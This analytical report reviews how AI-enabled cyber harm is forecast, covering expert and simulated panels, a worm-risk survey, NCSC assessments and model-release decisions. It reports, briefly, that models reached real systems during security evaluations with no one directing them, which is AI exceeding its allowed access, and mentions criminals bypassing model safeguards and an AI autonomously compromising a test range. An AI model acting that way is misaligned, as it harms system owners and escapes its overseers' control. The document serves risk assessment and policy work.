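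On the scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts expected a much larger increase in harm than the simulated ones, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. If the human experts were right, the other eight models may understate the risk. But the models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders don't respond, which would tend to overstate it. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, and suggest using the models to compare risks and find where experts disagree.

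The models also became outdated quickly. The researchers set the "current" level of AI at solving 55% of the Cybench tasks, but by early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 was solving 93%. Within months, AI had almost reached what they had treated as a distant upper limit on that benchmark.

### Simulated panels

If simulated experts were reliable, an agency could update its estimates every time a new model came out. Lorenz and Fritz tested this idea with panels of five, including a malware analyst, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer, all played by the same language model. (Fritz is also one of the authors of the SaferAI study.)

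Researchers hid one result from a table of benchmark scores and asked a panel to predict it from the others. For example, a panel might see how 19 AI agents had done on Cybench and estimate the score of a twentieth. Across three hacking benchmarks, the predictions of panels played by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the real scores. Their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 points for guessing the average of the other scores.

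The panels were using what they knew about the AI agents. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation disappeared on two of the three benchmarks and became slightly negative. The panels were also worse at judging their own uncertainty. The true score fell inside their plausible ranges only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

Predicting a benchmark score is much easier than estimating harm because the panel can see how similar agents did on the same test, and mostly has to decide where the missing score falls among theirs. No comparable set of reliable figures exists for AI-enabled damage. Benchmark scores are also only the starting point in SaferAI's models. A panel that predicts them perfectly may still have no idea how many criminals would use the AI or how much a break-in would cost.

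Predictions can also correlate highly with the true values and still be far too high or too low. If the true losses in three countries were $1 billion, $2 billion and $4 billion, and a panel predicted $10 billion, $20 billion and $40 billion, the correlation would be 1.0 even though each prediction was ten times too high. The errors were small for the benchmark scores, but nobody can measure them for harm.

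Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that their tests are only a partial validation, so they also compared the simulated panels with human ones. An earlier SaferAI study had asked two groups of people how likely an attacker with AI was to develop working malware. The two human groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by only 5.0 points. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, the simulated panels came close to the human experts on probabilities but diverged on the number of attackers and attempts. Agreement with human experts doesn't show that the simulated estimates are accurate, because the experts may be wrong too. The panels also disagreed on quantities that benchmarks provide little evidence about, and much of the danger could come from a rise in attempts.

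The comparison also revealed a badly worded question. The instructions for estimating ransom payments gave the share of victims who pay (30%) and the average amount those victims pay ($550,000). Four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of these figures, $165,000, although they were supposed to estimate the amount paid by victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. This is an advantage of simulation, because rerunning a human panel to fix one sentence would have taken weeks.

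The five experts in a simulated panel are hardly independent. On the ransomware questions, changing an expert's biography but not the language model changed the first-round answers by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while changing the model but not the biography changed them by 4.8 points. After the experts had seen one another's arguments, the difference between biographies shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. Close agreement within such a panel is therefore misleading as a sign of certainty, and using several models would give a better idea of the uncertainty.

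### GovAI's worm survey

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers a much narrower danger. It examines how much AI would increase the risk of attacks like WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that destroyed or locked data around the world in 2017. A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

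They argue that the main obstacle for an attacker is developing what they call an elite exploit, which works on more than ten million computers, gives extensive control over each and requires no action from the victim. Both 2017 worms relied on exploits that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. The survey therefore asked respondents to imagine that a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled hackers, working alone and full-time for three months, to develop an elite exploit. Respondents were also told to assume that the AI was open-weight and had no safeguards. For comparison, they estimated the risk if AI stopped improving.

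Eight cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters (people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments) took part in July and August 2025. Four experts and 13 superforecasters answered a second set of questions the following December and January. They received a 16-page briefing, and Halstead and Righetti had removed their own estimates from it to avoid influencing the answers.

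| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, no further AI progress | About 12% | About 5% |
| The same chance, if AI enables elite exploits | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage, if AI enables elite exploits | $67 billion | $33 billion |

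The experts and the superforecasters both thought that the AI would roughly triple the chance of a $10 billion worm, but they disagreed about the starting chance. The increase was therefore about 29 percentage points for the experts and 10 for the superforecasters. At $10 billion per event, those increases add $2.9 billion and $1 billion a year in expected losses, which could lead to different decisions about how much to spend on prevention.

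Halstead and Righetti also estimated the risk from its parts. For each of five classes of attacker, they multiplied the chance of having the ability by the chance that at least one member would be willing to launch a worm. This gives a probability p for each class, and the classes combine as follows:

chance of an attack = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × (1 − p3) × (1 − p4) × (1 − p5)

They multiplied the result by their own estimate of the damage from one attack, $1 billion to $150 billion. By this method, AI that enabled elite exploits would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm.

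The estimates of willingness show where people disagreed.

| Chance that at least one would be willing within a year | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hobbyists | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professionals | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Teams of ten experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| States with about 100 skilled hackers | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| States with about 1,000 skilled hackers | 3% | 35% | 5% |

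Everyone agreed that among many thousands of individual hackers, somebody would be willing. What holds these people back is a lack of skill, so in this model AI that supplies the skill has a large effect. If a class is 85% likely to contain a willing attacker and its chance of being able rises from 1% to 30%, the chance of an attack from that class goes from under 1% to about 26%. (The two ability figures are invented.)

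Halstead and Righetti gave organised teams a much lower figure than the superforecasters did, because criminal gangs had the skill to launch destructive worms between 1998 and 2008 but, as far as anyone knows, never did. A worm that spreads everywhere attracts the police and may hit the gang's own country. The superforecasters evidently gave this history much less weight, perhaps because they thought that at least one of hundreds of groups was bound to be reckless. The question covers the whole class, so the answer depends on how many groups people think exist. Halstead and Righetti say they should have asked about that number separately.

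### Asking about the parts or the whole

SaferAI's approach relies on total damage being easier to estimate from its parts than directly. The alternative is to show experts everything known about an AI model and ask them how much damage it will cause in a year.

A good argument for asking experts directly for the total is that the parts affect one another. If AI makes an attack more profitable, more criminals will try it, and if losses mount, companies and governments will spend more on defence. SaferAI's models leave out these reactions, but an expert estimating the total can allow for them and can also use evidence that two benchmarks miss. Agreement on the parts may be misleading too, because experts who accept every number in a model might still reject how its designers combined them.

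Supporters of breaking the problem down can reply that people find narrow questions easier and are more likely to interpret them the same way. The parts also show why two experts disagree and which step of an attack would be most useful to block. Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that splitting up a question sometimes makes estimates more accurate, and that simple models usually do at least as well as complicated ones when data are scarce. But errors in the same direction multiply, so overestimating each of four quantities by 50% makes the result about five times too high.

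GovAI's survey suggests that direct answers aren't reliable either. Halstead and Righetti calculated expected yearly damage from the estimated chance of a $10 billion worm without further AI progress, assuming that such a worm would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. The result was $2.4 billion for the median expert and about $1 billion for the median superforecaster. But when asked for the total damage from all worms of this kind, experts gave a median of $15 billion and superforecasters $10 billion. This total includes smaller and repeated attacks, but Halstead and Righetti doubt these could explain the gap, since the largest worms should cause most of the damage.

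A likelier explanation is that people have trouble estimating very small probabilities. The survey calculated expected damage from the probabilities respondents gave to different amounts, and the median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance to damage of between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If such a disaster cost $3 trillion, that answer alone would add $3 billion a year to the expected damage, about three times the historical average for major worms. Few people can tell whether 0.1% or 0.01% is the better estimate, but the choice changes the result by billions of dollars.

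Halstead and Righetti considered the higher totals implausible and gave more weight to the lower estimates. This seems reasonable, since the historical record supports the lower estimates, but it means the organisers used their own judgement to choose between the panel's answers. It is still best to ask about both the parts and the whole, because readers who see a large gap between the results will know not to rely on either.

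### Who answered, and whether anyone can check

Neither SaferAI's panel nor GovAI's can represent the security profession as a whole. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine accepted. GovAI invited 33 people and chose its experts partly because they were easy to reach. Some of them had also commented on drafts of the report. People who agree to spend weeks estimating AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, or have more faith in numbers.

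With so few experts, a single answer can also change the median a lot. GovAI's expert figures on willingness come from only four people. If four experts answered 2%, 10%, 60% and 80%, the median would be 35%, but without the 60% answer it would be 10%.

Both panels answered before most of the evidence from 2026 existed. SaferAI's experts worked from benchmark tasks and figures for attacks without AI, and GovAI's from a briefing about worms. They didn't know about Mythos Preview's exploits, the Zero Energy results or the attacks with ARTEX. GovAI's respondents expected AI to enable elite exploits only around 2030. Halstead and Righetti now think that forecast looks conservative, and they can't rule out that a model like Mythos Preview would already meet the condition if anyone released it without safeguards. The damage estimates assume that the condition holds, so this possibility doesn't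 make them wrong, but it does make them more urgent.

GovAI's respondents also could not discuss their answers, so the survey was not a Delphi study. A respondent who misunderstood a question could not find that out from the others, and Halstead and Righetti suggest adding a discussion in future surveys.

The main estimates are almost impossible to check, because one set assumes a study that nobody carried out and the other assumes that AI stopped improving in 2025. Even if the study had been carried out, one year of outcomes would do little to show which group was more accurate. The experts' 41% estimate implies a 59% chance of no $10 billion worm, and the superforecasters' 15% implies an 85% chance. After a year without such a worm, a reader who had trusted both groups equally should be only 59% confident that the superforecasters were closer.

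Some of the parts are easier to test. Researchers could run a trial to measure what share of moderately skilled hackers can develop a given kind of exploit with AI. With 40 participants and a result of 25%, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, which is far better than a guess. They could also test many of SaferAI's step-by-step probabilities on a cyber range. But they can't recruit a hostile state's hackers for a trial, or use one to measure whether a criminal gang would risk releasing a worm.

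Murray and colleagues argue that publishing numbers at least makes mistakes visible. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and yearly losses hardly change, the modelers will have to explain why. A warning that the risk will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong. But this works only if somebody counts the losses from that kind of attack, and the public data are too patchy for most of SaferAI's nine scenarios. Of the participants in the two studies, only the superforecasters were chosen for a measured record of accuracy, which they had earned by forecasting geopolitics.

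## How past forecasts have fared

Most predictions about AI and hacking have no date, so nobody can show that they were wrong. Enough time has passed to check a few of the dated ones. Forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too cautious. Forecasts of attacks have been vaguer, and the records for checking them are worse.

### Predictions of capability

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months at 80% reliability. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "significantly outperformed" even the faster trend, according to an AISI post quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

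Small differences in doubling time compound quickly:

growth = 2^(months elapsed / doubling time)

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 2.8 times | 4.8 times |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 5.9 times | 14 times |
| 4.2 months (METR, for software tasks) | 7.2 times | 20 times |

METR's figure is close to AISI's second one, so the speed is probably not a quirk of AISI's hacking tasks.

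A doubling time describes past growth and becomes a forecast only when someone extrapolates it. Choosing which period to measure also takes judgement. AISI's February figure covers the period since late 2024, based on a judgement that the pace changed when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

If time horizons double every 4.7 months, they should grow by only about a third in two months. By spring, the newest models were too capable for AISI's test suite, so AISI could tell that they had exceeded the trend but not by how much.

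AISI also could not tell whether the new models were an "isolated break" or the start of a faster trend, and forecasts depend heavily on which it was. If a single jump tripled the horizon and growth then continued at the old rate, a forecast based on the old trend would be too low by a factor of three after both one year and two. If the doubling time had instead fallen to three months, the same forecast would be too low by a factor of 2.7 after one year and more than seven after two.

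Expert forecasts were also cautious. In the worm survey that Halstead and Righetti ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, respondents also predicted when AI would meet the survey's condition on elite exploits. The median expert expected this in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. At the time, the best models were good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into working exploits. A few months after the last responses, Mythos Preview was writing exploits for flaws in every major operating system.

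Halstead and Righetti now call both dates conservative, but they do not think AI has met the condition, because nobody has publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. The forecast therefore depends on a company's decision about release as well as technical progress. If no such model became public until 2031, the median expert's date would be correct even though the expert had badly misjudged the technology. Such a long delay seems unlikely while open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, but an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would still have to prove useful to moderately skilled people to meet the condition.

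The superforecasters, who were not chosen for their knowledge of hacking, predicted a date two years earlier than the experts did. This difference is weak evidence that the superforecasters understood the technology better, because the survey was small and neither date has arrived.

These forecasts all underestimated AI progress, and Zero Energy's builders also expected it to last longer than it did. But the errors partly share a cause. Anyone who failed to foresee the sudden improvement in exploit writing in spring 2026 would have forecast too little progress on time horizons, elite exploits and cyber ranges. AISI cut its estimate from eight months to 4.7 before that improvement, so the improvement doesn't explain the whole pattern.

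### What "unlikely" means

In its forecasts of attacks, the NCSC uses the same fixed vocabulary as other British intelligence analysts. Each term stands for a range of probabilities.

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
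| Almost certain | 95% or more |

On this scale, about three in ten "unlikely" events should happen, although in ordinary speech people often use the word for things they think will not happen. Analysts whose "unlikely" events never happened would be making a mistake.

Forecasters often grade such predictions with the Brier score:

score = (probability − outcome)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability it gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecast of 30% scores 0.09 if the event does not happen and 0.49 if it does. A "realistic possibility" of 45% scores 0.20 if the event does not happen and 0.30 if it does, so an analyst who uses that term can never score very well or very badly.

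A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, and ten are not much better. If events rated at 30% do happen 30% of the time, there is about a 92% chance that between one and five out of ten will occur. If they actually happen half the time, which would be a serious forecasting error, that chance is still about 62%. The NCSC has published only three assessments of AI and cyberattacks, and most of their judgements are either still open or too loosely worded to grade.

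### Three assessments

The NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024 and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. A third forecast came out with the agency's annual review on 3 November 2026.

| | January 2024 | May 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Two years | To 2027 | To 2028 |
| Amount of harm | AI almost certain to increase the volume and impact of attacks | AI almost certain to make threats more frequent and intense | States and criminals highly likely to use AI to increase scale and efficiency |
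| Methods | Improved versions of existing ones | Highly likely to be improved versions of existing ones | Mainly existing ones, faster and at larger scale |
| Most advanced uses | Unlikely before 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks unlikely | States highly likely to use AI routinely |

The forecast about methods has held up best. In the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with one of four familiar methods, according to The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026): exploiting public-facing applications, phishing, misusing valid accounts or exploiting remote-access services. The NCSC deserves only modest credit, because attackers had relied on these methods for years and the safest forecast was that they would continue.

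The NCSC's judgement about volume and impact was bolder. It covered the two years to January 2026, and the NCSC gave it at least a 95% chance of being right. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that attacks had become more numerous but that AI's effect on their frequency was still unknown, so nobody could say whether the forecast was right.

In 2024, the NCSC suggested its own test, writing that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI effectively. That test is too easy to pass, because recorded attacks can also increase for reasons unrelated to AI.

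In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC also graded how much AI would help three classes of attacker at five tasks. It expected novices to gain most in phishing and related deception, and expected AI to give little or no help to anyone in moving between machines inside a network. Only 6.5% of the accounts that Anthropic banned in the year to March 2026 used Claude to move between machines, which fits the NCSC's expectation. But 67% used it to develop malware, a task where the NCSC had expected only minimal to moderate help for most attackers. Neither percentage measures how much Claude helped, because people may often use a tool for tasks where it helps them only slightly.

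In May 2025 the NCSC judged it highly likely that the most important technical advance would be AI's help in finding flaws and writing exploits, and it was right. Mythos Preview appeared 11 months later. In October 2026, governments and companies rushed to install updates after people using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of the world's websites (Burrows (2026), in *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says*). Edinburgh's city council took its website offline.

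The NCSC was less accurate about who would benefit. In both of the older assessments, it expected the most advanced uses to require specialist expertise and good training data, and so to be limited to well-resourced groups, above all capable states. The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 were probably working for a state, but they relied on a commercial model that anyone could pay for and on ordinary open-source hacking tools. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that lone individuals were using similar methods. Most of this evidence comes from one company, but it suggests that the NCSC overestimated how long a shortage of data and expertise would hold weaker attackers back.

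The NCSC was more accurate about how criminals would get their tools. In 2025, it said skilled criminals were highly likely to focus on bypassing models' safeguards and repurposing AI penetration-testing software. ARTEX, the tool at the centre of the autumn 2026 attacks, fits the second part of that prediction.

### Fully automated attacks

In its most disputed judgement from May 2025, the NCSC rated the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" as "unlikely to 2027", which means a 25–35% chance on its scale. It added that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop". "To 2027" could mean until the start or the end of that year, so in December 2026 the forecast had between a few weeks and about a year left to run.

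Only an advanced, fully automated attack that runs from beginning to end would prove the forecast wrong. No publicly confirmed case meets all three conditions.

| | Ran without a person's guidance | Ran from first access to final harm | Advanced | Real victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | No, people chose targets and approved key steps | In a few cases | Debatable, since the tools were ordinary | Yes |
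| Zero Energy, 2026 | Yes | No, it began inside the network and ended at administrative control | Yes | No |
| ARTEX attacks, autumn 2026 | Unclear | In some cases | No, the weaknesses were familiar | Yes |

Other cases were automated but basic. Martin reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations with no criminal directing them, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed credentials.

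The forecast could already be called wrong only if "development" means building the ability to carry out such an attack, rather than carrying one out. The Zero Energy results come close on that reading, but they fall short of "end-to-end" because the faulty router gave the models a head start.

The second part of the judgement, that attackers will "need" to stay involved, has fared worse. This is a claim about capability, which researchers can test in a laboratory. On Zero Energy, at least, GPT-6.2 Astra needed no human involvement. Whether the same is true against a company whose staff are watching for intruders remains untested.

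The lack of a confirmed attack is also weaker evidence than it looks, because investigators can tell from a victim's records how quickly an intruder moved, but not whether a person was approving each step. To confirm that an attack was fully automated, they would probably need the attacker's machine or the AI company's logs. The NCSC's forecast could therefore be wrong without anyone finding out.

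In November 2026 the agency made a similar forecast, this time running to 2028. It expects attackers to use AI mainly to speed up and scale existing techniques, not to hand over entire attacks to autonomous systems, according to O'Sullivan's *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). Four weeks later the agency called the Zero Energy result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The two statements are compatible, since attackers may not use an ability that already exists. But the forecast still has until 2028 to run, and part of the case for it was that the technology was not ready.

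### Warnings that seemed early

In June 2026 the Five Eyes agencies wrote, in the alert quoted by Martin, that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They did not specify how many months, and Martin pointed out in September that the nature of the "fundamental transformation" they foresaw was unclear. A sceptic could fairly have called the warning premature until late November, when the NCSC reported its marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Because the forecast was so vague, someone could have judged it wrong on 3 November and right on 24 November, and neither verdict would have been clearly correct.

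Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, made a more specific prediction on 21 September. He thought AI-enabled attacks would probably grow because defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. The agency later said the rise began that month. But Chismon was one of three people who wrote the post reporting this (Martin), so he helped judge his own forecast. He may also have seen early signs of the rise when he made the prediction. An independent count of attacks would be better evidence of his foresight.

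Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, predicted in June that hackers would use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology at scale by 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. If the autumn's attacks count as "at scale", his prediction came true more than a year early. In November he warned of "a real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. That phrase is not on the NCSC's probability scale, and a listener could interpret it as anything from a 10% to a 70% chance.

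Next year's NCSC figures will provide a partial check. In the year to 31 August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 incidents and rated 80 as nationally significant. That year ended just before the reported rise began, so its figures can serve as a baseline. However, they do not separate out attacks that used AI, and companies may report more readily after a year of alarming headlines. The government also plans to require more organisations to report serious incidents within 24 hours, which could raise the count even if attacks stayed level.

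### Which forecasts people remember

Forecasts often lose their qualifications as they spread. In November the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028, which leaves a 10–20% chance that they will not. The headline on Burrows's story was that the UK "will face" AI attacks on its infrastructure, though the first sentence said "will likely". The Straits Times' headline, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), also left out the probability. If no such attack occurs, many readers will remember a false alarm, even though the NCSC had allowed for that result.

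The same forecast will be hard to score even with its exact wording. "AI-powered malware" could mean a program that queries a model while it runs, as LameHug did, or any program that AI helped to write. In the ransomware case that Sophos investigated, AI agents had helped build the malware but left no sign of AI in the finished files. If the victim had been a power company, the forecast would have come true only under the second definition.

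Events can also seem to confirm a forecast about AI when AI played no part in them. In October 2026, hackers turned up the temperature in French supermarkets' refrigerators, and the food thawed. Three weeks later, Horne warned about AI and a future in which "food isn't on shelves". Horne said that the supermarket attack had not involved AI. The refrigeration systems were out of date and connected directly to the internet with default passwords (Burrows).

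A forecaster who picked the right date by luck can also look skilled in hindsight. If twelve commentators had each predicted a surge in AI attacks in a different month of 2026, one of them would have looked prescient whichever month it came. A fair test has to include the other eleven forecasts, but few people keep a record of the ones that failed.

### Trends against judgement

Good evidence shows that forecasters underestimated capability, but nobody can measure how far they misjudged harm. Test scores reveal errors about capability within weeks of a new model's release, but errors about harm can stay hidden for years because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI. Forecasters may have been just as wrong about attacks as about capability, in either direction.

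It is also uncertain whether extending trends works better than asking people, but the evidence on capability leans towards trends. On Epoch AI's index, a forecast that extended the existing trend in exploit writing would have been off by about seven months for Mythos Preview. If an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview met GovAI's condition in 2027, the median superforecaster would have been off by about two years and the median expert by about four.

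The comparison is unfair to the survey's respondents. They made their forecasts before the results were known, while Epoch AI drew its trend line afterward, in June 2026. The respondents' question was also harder, because it included what ordinary hackers could do with the model and whether anyone would release it.

A clearer advantage of trends is that they can be updated quickly. AISI revised its doubling time after three months. The NCSC's second and third assessments were 18 months apart, and at AISI's February rate the time horizon would have grown 14-fold in between. The NCSC warned in the second assessment that "technical surprise is likely", but readers couldn't tell from that warning which of the other judgements to distrust.

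Attacks have no comparable trend to extrapolate. Japan's monthly breach reports come closest, but even they showed little sign of October's jump beforehand. AISI does not offer its own trend as a substitute. In the post that Help Net Security quotes, it warned that its evidence does not show when AI will reach particular thresholds, or how the models would perform against a company actively defending itself.

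## Matching the evidence to the decision

How to rank the sources depends on the decision, because each decision affects a different step between an AI model and a harmful attack. A company about to release a model controls who can use it, while a hospital setting its security budget can only make its own network harder to break into. The two also lose different amounts if they are wrong.

| Decision | Link that matters most | Best source | Costlier error |
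|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Attackers' access to a capability | Cyber ranges, expert testing and tests of safeguards | Releasing too soon, if the weights are open |
| Issuing a national warning | Number of attackers and attempts | Attack records, plus tests for the months ahead | Silence, unless warnings become routine |
| Setting an organisation's security budget | Probability of success against its own systems | Penetration tests and its own incident records | Neglecting a basic weakness |
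| Writing law | Damage, and who has a reason to prevent it | Several years of incident records | Fixing a bad rule in place |

### How likely a loss has to be

Decision-makers seldom need proof that a loss is coming. A simple rule is to act when:

probability of the loss × loss avoided > cost of acting

Suppose a government could spend $10 million on a measure that would prevent a $500 million loss. The measure is worth taking if the loss has a probability above 10/500, or 2%. An official who waited until the loss was more likely than not would be using a threshold 25 times too high. If the measure worked only half the time, it would prevent an average of $250 million in losses, so the threshold would be 4%.

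The rule also shows which disagreements matter. In GovAI's worm survey, the experts' answers implied that AI could add $2.9 billion a year in expected losses from worms that cause $10 billion in damage, while the superforecasters' answers implied $1 billion. A measure that would prevent the whole increase is justified on both estimates if it costs less than $1 billion a year, and on neither if it costs more than $2.9 billion. A government needs to know which group is right only if the cost falls between those figures.

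More research is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. Suppose an official thinks the yearly probability of the $500 million loss is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. Acting now has an expected net benefit of $5 million (3% of $500 million, minus the $10 million cost). An instant study that revealed the true probability would raise this to $7.5 million, because the official could save the $10 million if the probability was 1%. But if the study takes three months and the risk is spread evenly over the year, the measure would miss a quarter of the risk. The expected net benefit would then be about $4.4 million, so waiting would be worse than acting now, even if the study were free.

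### What false alarms cost

At a 2% probability, 49 of every 50 such measures will guard against a loss that would not have happened. The spending may be sensible on average, but the people who pay for it see 49 false alarms. They may ignore the next one, and meanwhile they have put off other work. If each false alarm costs something beyond the measure itself, the threshold becomes:

probability > (cost of acting + cost of a false alarm) / (loss avoided + cost of a false alarm)

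If the extra cost is $20 million, the threshold in the example rises from 2% to about 5.8%. An agency that issues warnings often should therefore require stronger evidence for each one.

This could have happened in 2026. A security team that spent the summer installing patches in response to the Five Eyes warning might reasonably have felt misled when Martin reported in September that attacks had not risen to match, and might have relaxed just before the NCSC's "marked rise" began. The patches would still have protected the team against ordinary criminals. A false alarm wastes less when the measures it prompts are useful anyway than when an organisation buys something that helps only against a threat that never materialises.

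The threshold rule is least helpful for extreme losses. If the $10 million measure would avoid a $1 trillion loss, it would be worth taking even if the probability of that loss were only 0.001%. Nobody can tell a probability of 0.001% from one of 0.0001%, and a government that acted on every claim of an extreme but unlikely loss would run out of money.

### Warning time

Even a correct warning is useless if it arrives too late. Warning time is the period between defenders learning about a capability and attackers being able to use it. It depends partly on how soon open-weight models have the capability, because anyone can remove their safeguards.

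In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, the better of the two, GLM-5.2, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On longer attacks in cyber ranges, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It also says its simple set-up probably slightly underestimated the open models.

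AISI also cautions that the 4-to-7-month lag may not hold for later advances. The closed models in the comparison came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. If the lag had held, open-weight models would have matched those two between August and November 2026, so testing the best open models against them would be a quick check. The same lag would put an open-weight equal of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, between March and June 2027. The NCSC, using a lag of four to six months, thinks open models will likely reach capability comparable to the Zero Energy results during 2027, according to KBY Technologies.

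An attacker can partly make up for using a weaker model by running it more times if it is cheap. AISI estimates that a full-length range run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. If each DeepSeek run had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the 71 succeeded would be about 50%. Extra runs would not help, though, if the model lacked a necessary skill.

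Defenders get no warning time from attackers who use stolen accounts or get round a closed model's safeguards, because these attackers can have a new capability as soon as the company releases it. Defenders can also have less time to deal with individual flaws. City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK’s national infrastructure* reports the NCSC's estimate that the time from a flaw's discovery to its use in attacks had already shrunk to days and that AI could cut it to hours.

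| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Patching internet-facing systems, as the NCSC now advises | Hours |
| A typical company closing half of its open flaws | About 4 months |
| Open-weight models matching earlier closed ones | 4 to 7 months |
| California's AI safety law SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | About 1 year |
| The EU's AI Act, from proposal to its first duties for general-purpose models | Over 4 years |

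The patching estimate assumes that a company fixes 15% of its open flaws every month, the typical rate that Jacobs and colleagues cite, and that no new flaws appear. After seven months, 32% would still be open. Companies can fix the most dangerous flaws first, but they can't patch everything at once. The National Academies note that teams have to validate alerts, coordinate with one another and install patches carefully to avoid causing other problems, and that AI can't speed up this work as easily as it can speed up an attacker's.

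Governments can issue a warning and companies can fix their most exposed systems within the open-weight lag. A legislature that starts work after seeing a test result will usually finish after the capability has spread.

### Releasing a model

Attack records are of little use in deciding whether to release a model, because nobody will have used it in an attack yet unless it leaked or an insider misused it. The company can measure what the model can do with its safeguards off and how well the safeguards stop people from using those capabilities. It also needs to know what attackers can already get elsewhere, since releasing a model that adds nothing to the available tools does little harm.

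AISI points out that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. A company that keeps its model closed can tighten its rules after a mistake, though only after the first attackers have used the model. But too much caution can hinder defenders. OpenAI expected GPT-6 Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate defensive work, and at first it planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities.

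The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two cyber thresholds. A model is "High" if it removes a bottleneck to larger attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. "Critical" is the higher threshold, and AISI's Zero Energy results support that rating for the Astra models. Both thresholds describe what a model can do, without requiring evidence that criminals would use it, that it would help them more than other tools, or that anyone had suffered a loss.

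OpenAI also acted before it was sure. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded in early August that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work with the model unless that work met stricter security requirements, and it extended its monitoring. Less than four weeks later, it announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold. This fits the threshold rule, because a pause of a few weeks is a small loss compared with the harm a Critical model might do.

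For the final rating, OpenAI combined public and private benchmarks with expert-led assessments. In those assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to build an attack that let a web page run commands on the computer. That is better evidence about real software than a puzzle score, but OpenAI was judging its own model. Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. The two findings may be compatible, since companies can harden a system to very different degrees. But without an agreed definition of "hardened", two honest assessors could give the same model different ratings.

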